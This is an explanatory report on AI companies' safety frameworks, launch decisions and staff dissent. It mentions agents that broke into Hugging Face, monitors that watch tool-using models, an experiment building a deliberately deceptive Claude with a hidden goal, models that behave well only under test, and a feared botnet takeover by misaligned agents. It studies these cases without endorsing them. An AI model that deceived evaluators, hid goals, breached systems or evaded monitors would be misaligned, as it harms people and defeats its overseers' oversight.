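# Why AI companies keep scaling despite internal safety concerns, and what safety staff risk by raising alarms

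## How an AI company decides whether to train or release a model

Frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others) train the most capable general AI models. They improve their models mainly by scaling, which means training each new model with more computing power, data and reinforcement learning (trial-and-error practice with automatic rewards). Since 2023, several have conceded in writing that a future model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might break into well-defended computer systems with little human help.

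Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards, or write the rules and reports that a release depends on. They report their findings to executives who are also responsible for revenue, investors' money and the company's position against its rivals. When a test result casts doubt on a planned launch, someone has to decide whether to continue, delay or stop, and the employees who argued for stopping usually still work at the company afterwards.

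A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards before the company continues. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports that these policies tend to include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and some internal and external oversight. Companies wrote these policies for themselves, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as a "voluntary framework". But OpenAI now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to satisfy a California statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's rules on who decides are still in an appendix to its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

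The Preparedness Framework concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied these rules to Astra, the first model it classified as Critical.

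### The training run

A company first decides whether to commit computing power to a training run, well before any launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has little influence on this decision. Its tests apply to deployments, including some large internal ones, and OpenAI applies them during training only if it forecasts severe risk before release. An engineer who thinks a planned run is unwise can tell the people in charge of it, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. But the 2025 text does not provide for a committee vote on whether to start a run.

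OpenAI tightened its practices after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment-bound models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated monitors also watch models that use tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At most other points in the process, uncertainty about safety only leads to a report to more senior staff. Executives can presumably order the paused work to resume. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model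 activity it covers.

By November OpenAI was describing three stages: research inside sealed-off systems, internal use by its own employees, and external release. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. A model in internal use may already be writing code and running tools inside the company, so the decision about external release can come long after the model has begun to have effects.

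### Tests of capability and of safeguards

Once a model exists, OpenAI tests how much harm a determined user could do with it. Testers use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available. They start with automated tests, each with a score that OpenAI has set in advance as a warning sign. Human experts or outside laboratories can then run slower tests. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

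The results go into a Capabilities Report, where testers can also record doubts about how to interpret the scores. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study. The committee can overrule testers whether or not they are worried about the model, because OpenAI has it judge all the evidence rather than tie its decision to a score.

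Astra reached this point in early August 2026. OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity and paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, stating that a suitably equipped Astra could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

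Under its 2025 rule for a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company itself writes the standard that ends the halt. OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra in August and let other work continue, and whether that followed the rule depends on when one thinks the standard was in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The people who test the models may have changed too. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups, but this summary is machine-written and is weak evidence.

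Safeguard tests instead examine what would prevent the harm a model is capable of causing. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious users who exploit the model and a misaligned model that does damage on its own. For malicious users, staff may argue that the model keeps refusing under attack, that monitors catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy customers get access. For a misaligned model, they may argue that it cannot carry out a harmful task alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it cannot reach anything it could damage. Testers then try to break the protections on which the argument relies. Their findings make up a Safeguards Report, which includes an estimate of the remaining risk.

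The Safety Advisory Group also reads this report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants those proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the danger, which amounts to a mild instruction to look for options short of refusal.

A company can usually find an alternative to shelving a risky model. It can limit what the model does, for instance by cutting off its internet access or training it to decline certain work. It can add monitoring. It can also restrict who uses the model, as OpenAI did on 5 November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the first users were a small group of vetted customers, and approved security professionals were to get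 access over the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The ability that earned the model its "Critical" rating is also its selling point, which is one reason a company would rather restrict access than shelve the model.

Delay is the other common choice. Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week postponement proactive and denied that a particular safety or security risk had prompted it. Anthropic also set a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, an internal limit that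 customers would not notice.

### Outside testers and the safety report

Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a launch warrants them and good ones are available. The Safety Advisory Group considers their opinions along with other evidence, but the testers have no vote. For Astra, OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to examine the model's cyber abilities before release.

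In November 2026 the company went further and signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can talk to the researchers responsible and get access to material such as source code, training data and partly trained versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so an outsider will be involved at the stage the written framework covers least. OpenAI linked the agreements to a commitment it had made under a White House accord. An outside tester who can publish has leverage that an employee mostly lacks, though that leverage depends on embarrassing the company.

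OpenAI publishes a system card when it launches a model, describing the tests and safeguards, and under its newer framework it also writes a model report. The company must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable change would undo that reasoning. OpenAI may redact what it publishes, but employees can request a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. This gives a researcher outside the review some way to check whether the public version is fair. In Anthropic's equivalent, the Risk Report, the company must also give its reasoning on whether a model's benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying it.

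### The committee and the chief executive

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff, and the framework does not name them, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted in April 2025. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. If the members disagree, the chair decides for the committee.

What the committee produces is a recommendation. The decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person whom the chief executive designates, and whose responsibilities begin with this one:

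> "Making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks"

Those decisions include whether to launch a model. Under the same appendix, leadership can also decide without the committee's participation, and the committee cannot "filibuster". In its newer framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the person who accepts the risk also wants to know whether the launch can go ahead. The committee also recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them.

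OpenAI's board oversees the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership and review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that OpenAI's directors must weigh only the company's mission when they decide on safety. The appendix has no step at which the Safety Advisory Group takes a disagreement to the board, so directors would have to learn of it some other way before they could overrule a launch. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to guard the company's public purpose, have an approval role in certain cases where the argument for proceeding rests on what rivals are doing, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

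In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That is looser than the 2025 text, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. The difference may only reflect loose wording in a blog post.

### What an objector has at stake

Nearly everyone in this chain is an employee, and most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, which means either side can end the job at any time without notice or a stated reason. However, a contract may promise more protection, Montana requires good cause after a probationary period, and various statutes forbid dismissal for particular reasons, such as race or making certain reports to the authorities. A safety researcher who challenges a dismissal therefore generally has to show that the company acted for a forbidden reason. Employment law differs in other countries. British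 law, which covers Google DeepMind's employees in London, requires a fair reason for dismissal after a qualifying period.

Equity, meaning shares, options or similar rights in the employer, often makes up most of an AI researcher's pay, so salary is often the smaller part of what a researcher loses with the job. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule, and anyone who leaves early normally forfeits the unvested part. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise the company. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it.

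The ways to dissent run roughly as follows, from the least exposed to the most:

1. A comment in a review. A tester writes a doubt into a report or raises it at a launch meeting. This is part of the job, and the likely cost is friction with colleagues who want to ship.
2. A memo to executives. The objector now has a name attached to a disagreement, in front of the people who control promotions and who will make the final decision anyway.
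3. An appeal to the board. At OpenAI this is the only internal step that can defeat the chief executive. It also goes over the heads of every manager the objector has.
4. Resignation. The salary stops and so does vesting. The objector also loses access to the evidence and any say in the next decision.
5. A public statement. To the losses above, a current employee adds a good chance of dismissal, and a former one may face a claim for breach of confidentiality or of a non-disparagement agreement. Future employers will read the statement too.
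6. A report to a regulator. The matter passes to officials with legal powers, and the person who reported it may spend years as a witness. California's attorney general, for one, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleged a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

The order near the bottom of the list is debatable. A report to a regulator can stay confidential, unlike a newspaper interview, and the law tends to protect it better. Companies have built channels near the top of the list. Anthropic's change log (2026) records a policy on reporting breaches of its framework, which bans retaliation and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Retaliation here means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other harm an employer imposes on a worker for raising a concern.

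### Where the three views part

There are three competing explanations of what happens to a safety warning in this process. The first is that companies override their safety staff because of commercial pressure. The second is that a careful company has to stay at the frontier, because if it stops alone, less careful developers will set the pace. The third is that companies already have good reason to be safe, since a serious accident would drive away customers, bring lawsuits and perhaps destroy the business.

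They disagree on questions that evidence can partly settle. Does competition lead a company to accept risks it would refuse if it had no rivals? Do the people who make the final decision gain by continuing? Do warnings from staff change what the company does, or only what it writes down? Do staff who object suffer for it, and if so, does the law protect them?

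## The view that commercial pressure overrides safety staff

Most people who argue that commercial pressure overrides safety staff have worked at the companies they criticise, and they rarely accuse former colleagues of bad faith. Their complaint is that capable, worried people keep going along with decisions that many of them think reckless. The argument runs like this:

1. The people who see the danger lack the authority to stop it. Safety staff test and advise, and the chief executive decides.
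2. The people with authority gain from speed. Investors and customers reward a launch, and a delay helps rivals.
3. The evidence is confidential. Outsiders can't check a dispute about an unreleased model, and the employees who could explain it have promised not to.
4. Internal warnings therefore fail unless someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an alarmed public, gives them force.

No single critic argues all of this at length. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI mostly concerns authority. "Right to Warn," a letter signed by 13 people, discusses money, secrecy and the need for outside scrutiny. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, described the pressure to compete and asked for limits that no company could set alone. David Robinson, who left OpenAI a month after Coxon's resignation, also found that he couldn't change the company from within, but he doubts that new rules would address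 the main problem.

### Leike and the promised computing power

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend, and the team worked on aligning future systems much more intelligent than humans. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Alignment researchers test their ideas on large models, so their share of computing power largely determines how many experiments they can run.

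Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build safe AI, but Leike wrote on X on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In a passage quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, he wrote that leaving was among the hardest things he had done because the problem he had been working on was so urgent.

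A few days later Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The original promise was vague, because OpenAI hadn't said how much computing power it had secured by mid-2023, or whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it near the end. OpenAI still had three years to deliver. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, it dissolved the team after Leike and Sutskever left and distributed the work elsewhere in the company, so nobody could hold it to its promise to the team anymore.

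Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right, that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. He later gave the New Yorker a different explanation for why safety researchers kept leaving, saying that his "vibes" don't fit with much of traditional AI safety (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*).

If the reporting is right, the head of a flagship safety team could not get resources his employer had publicly promised. This is fairly strong evidence that he lacked authority, but weaker evidence that commercial pressure was the reason. Leike blamed a focus on products, which suggests commercial pressure, but he did not describe a particular launch that went ahead for commercial reasons. Altman's remark leaves open the possibility that he disagreed with these researchers about how to make AI safe,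 and a chief executive can overrule people for that reason even in a company with no investors.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Leike's thread, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. That spring, the press had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories of *A Right to Warn*, had refused to sign the agreement.

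The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special forms of corporate governance are not enough to change this. They said the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. In their view, whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They concluded that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out.

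The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay. It would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protected trade secrets. And it would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that once a good anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first.

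The sharpest objection to the last principle came from Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He argued that the principle would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive discussions. This is a real drawback, because testers can't object to a launch they don't know about. OpenAI's official response was milder. The company said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate mattered, and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline.

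The signatories did not describe a specific danger that a company had hidden. That may be because, as they argue, they could not lawfully publish the evidence, but readers then have to take much of their case on trust.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and she feared that an advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to influence them in ways nobody could yet detect or prevent. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In the same week Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left with a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, so the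 letter is weak evidence that commercial pressure overrides safety staff.

### Coxon's two charges

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Nolan (2026) gave the day as Monday in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, but Forlini (2026), writing in the same magazine a day later, gave 8 September, and the Associated Press also gave Tuesday in ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

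Coxon had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and most computing-heavy phase of building a model. He had therefore worked on making models more capable and had not been on the safety staff. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, relays a report that he joined Anthropic only in July 2026, and adds that he left before any of his equity there had vested. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, warns that false claims about his tenure were circulating. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, thinks Coxon can credibly report what people at the two companies believe, but considers some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise.

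Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of irresponsibility, for different reasons. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understand the stakes well, in his account, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, better information might change minds at OpenAI, but Anthropic's staff would learn nothing new from another internal memo about the danger.

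He also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press while telling colleagues in private that they are afraid. He thought a private company had no right to make this gamble for everyone else. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more achievable. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and suggested that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* also reports his appeal to researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions". Forlini complained that he never told the public what to do, which is fair, as his proposals were for companies, governments and fellow researchers.

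Two people still working at Anthropic later backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was right that people there believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). But he also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not endorse the charge of irresponsibility.

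Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. He added that the most senior employees are the most worried, as Nolan reports. If he is right, companies keep building even though the concerns reach the top.

Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Shortly before the resignation, Anthropic had also said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay calling for slower AI progress but not a halt to training.

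On 13 September, paddo wrote that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was reasonable then but looks too harsh now, because Anthropic later delayed training and releases. But it is hard to know what Coxon contributed. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists two reasons Amodei gave for his increased worry: the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help. People were already thinking about both before Coxon resigned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

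### Robinson on working habits

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

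Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and then strengthens the safeguards. He thought OpenAI had done very well by trial and error, and that this was part of the problem because it had led confident people to expect that they could fix whatever came up. He called this "unimpeded optimism". Engineers can correct a flaw in an ordinary product after release, but a company may not get a second chance with an AI system that escapes human control. Robinson therefore wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. His essay also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

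Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports, asked for two changes. First, AI companies should learn from fields that already know how to handle dangerous technology, above all nuclear power and aviation. These industries plan slowly and put several independent protections between a mistake and a disaster, because they assume somebody will eventually make a mistake. Second, before anyone builds systems much more capable than today's, researchers need new science to show that a model will behave well when nobody is watching. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* explains part of the worry: a model may recognise an alignment test, behave well to get a good score, and act differently in real use. If so, even an honest safety report can be falsely reassuring.

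He wrote that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture, Financial Express reported, so regulation was not his main demand, despite Engadget's headline. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he had thought about staying to fight over the culture, but considered it next to impossible because work at OpenAI moved so fast.

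OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training. The pauses did happen, but Robinson could reply that several came after something had already gone wrong, which is the habit he had criticized.

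### Whether the race or the culture is to blame

Coxon and Robinson both think the companies are moving too fast, but they would change different things. If the race between companies is the cause, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and may not make the world any safer, so the remedy has to bind several companies at once, through an agreement or a ban. If the working culture is the cause, OpenAI could start changing it immediately, without anyone's permission or a treaty with China. It could hire people who have run reactors or investigated air crashes, let them delay a launch, and accept fewer launches a year.

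Each remedy is weak without the other. Extra layers of protection take time, and a company that fears a rival will be tempted to cut back on them. An agreement to slow down would give everyone more time, but a company with the habits Robinson describes might use that time to prepare more launches. The airlines and nuclear operators in his comparison are careful partly because regulators license them, inspect them, and can ground an aircraft or shut a reactor. If OpenAI adopted their practices without the inspectors, its chief executive could still waive them in a busy month. Robinson's remedy may therefore need more outside enforcement than his remarks about rules and laws suggest.

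### Those who left and those who stayed

The main weakness of this view is that the best-known testimony for it comes from people who chose to leave. Employees who think their company handles warnings well have little reason to resign over safety or to write publicly about it. Most employees stayed, and journalists hear much less from them. Even a well-run company would have a few employees leave angry over the years, particularly if it hires people because they worry about catastrophe.

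The departures are also mixed evidence for this view. A Fortune (2024) article on OpenAI's loss of staff who worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI named eight people who left around the time of Leike's exit or soon after, including co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo estimated in the article that only about 16 of some 30 such staff remained. But Schulman said when he left for Anthropic that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of that support. When OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in 2026, Tom's Guide cautioned against assuming that she and other departing staff shared a motive.

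Not everyone who stayed is satisfied, either. Some would forfeit equity by leaving, and some think they can do more good inside. The July letter, signed by people who worked at the companies in question, had a hundred times as many signatories as the 2024 one. Hubinger and Marks stayed while saying publicly that their employer's technology might kill everyone. Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether someone who believes in it should keep working at Anthropic.

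## The view that a careful company has to stay at the frontier

Anthropic's seven founders, many of them in senior positions at OpenAI, faced a version of Hubinger and Coxon's disagreement there in 2020 and 2021 and left to start a competitor. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they said they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment to Vox, so this is only one side's account.

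Dario Amodei gave a fuller explanation in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thought the odds of disaster depended on who built AI and how, although people had often talked about them as fixed, like a roll of the dice. A careful company could therefore make the whole industry less dangerous than it would be without that company. He wrote this about six years after the split, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic defends its existence now than of what its founders argued about at the time.

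### Why stopping alone might make things worse

The argument starts with a prediction that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part. Some evidence for this comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If that gap held, a leading company that stopped for half a year would fall behind models that anyone can download and modify.

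If powerful AI is coming anyway, it matters who builds it. Amodei gives two examples. Whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well its developers test them. Whether people keep control of the model depends partly on whether its developers would hold it back when something looked wrong. If a careful company quit, its customers would turn to other developers, who might take fewer of these precautions.

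Some safety research requires a capable model. In 2023 Hubinger was building a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that deceived people on purpose. Its stated goal was to give helpful answers, but its secret goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training, which rewards answers that people prefer, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told him it might disappear. Hubinger agreed, but said that they then wouldn't know whether they had tried hard enough to produce it. A weak model couldn't keep up the deception that such an experiment needs. Amodei compares alignment work on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

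But researchers only need access to a frontier model, and outside evaluators such as METR study these models without training any. The best reply is that these evaluators see only what the companies let them see, and can't change the training process if they find a flaw in it.

Amodei also claims that a leading company can change its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. Governments also listen to a company with a leading product, and Amodei spoke at the United Nations in September 2026.

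Together, these steps imply that a careful company should keep building and press for a slowdown that binds everyone. Anthropic has moved towards this position. Kaplan defended its decision to weaken an earlier pledge to pause, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead, as quoted in itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

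### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together don't exist.

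*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the launch-day list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gave a total of 1,224 a day later, and by early August it had reached 1,324. Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. So did Leike, who now works at Anthropic, and Achiam, who had criticised the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. An early count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The blogger noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously absent.

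OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence of internal dissent, since most signatories were agreeing with their employers. It is better evidence that the people who run the companies also worry about the pace.

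Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would close immediately if engineers were this divided over its risk of collapse. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to human extinction. The letter's defenders can reply that this vagueness allowed people with very different fears to sign the same request.

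### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well, but he now argued that they could. He considered the matter urgent because of self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the attackers, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

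He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI progress may go. Some of this needs government help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
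3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. In these statements, none of the rivals committed to the second step, which is the one that would slow the companies down.

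Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. By November, though, he could welcome a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, and he was proposing American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

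Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would keep racing even if it knew that the others had stopped, so an agreement would need penalties. Amodei and Altman write as if they would gladly slow down together. If they mean it, the main obstacle is a lack of trust, which evaluators inside each company could do much to remedy.

### What Anthropic told investors

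Anthropic filed its share prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how much each one counts. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said she expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

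Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so falling behind for even half a year would be expensive. The warning confirms that the company sees caution as a competitive disadvantage. It doesn't show that Anthropic will cut back on safety, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

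The blogger thezvi concluded from the filing that, on pacing, Anthropic would host evaluators but otherwise expected the whole industry to act together. He also found that its core business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if that plan failed. Amodei had written in September that this process should go ahead "very carefully, if at all". A supporter of staying at the frontier could defend both the plan and the warning, since a company that gives up its place loses its influence over how others handle the process, but investors are now funding what frightens Amodei most.

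### Employees who share the fear and stay

Hubinger and Marks, two insiders who illustrate this view, confirmed Coxon's account of the danger in September 2026 and kept their jobs. Hubinger added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

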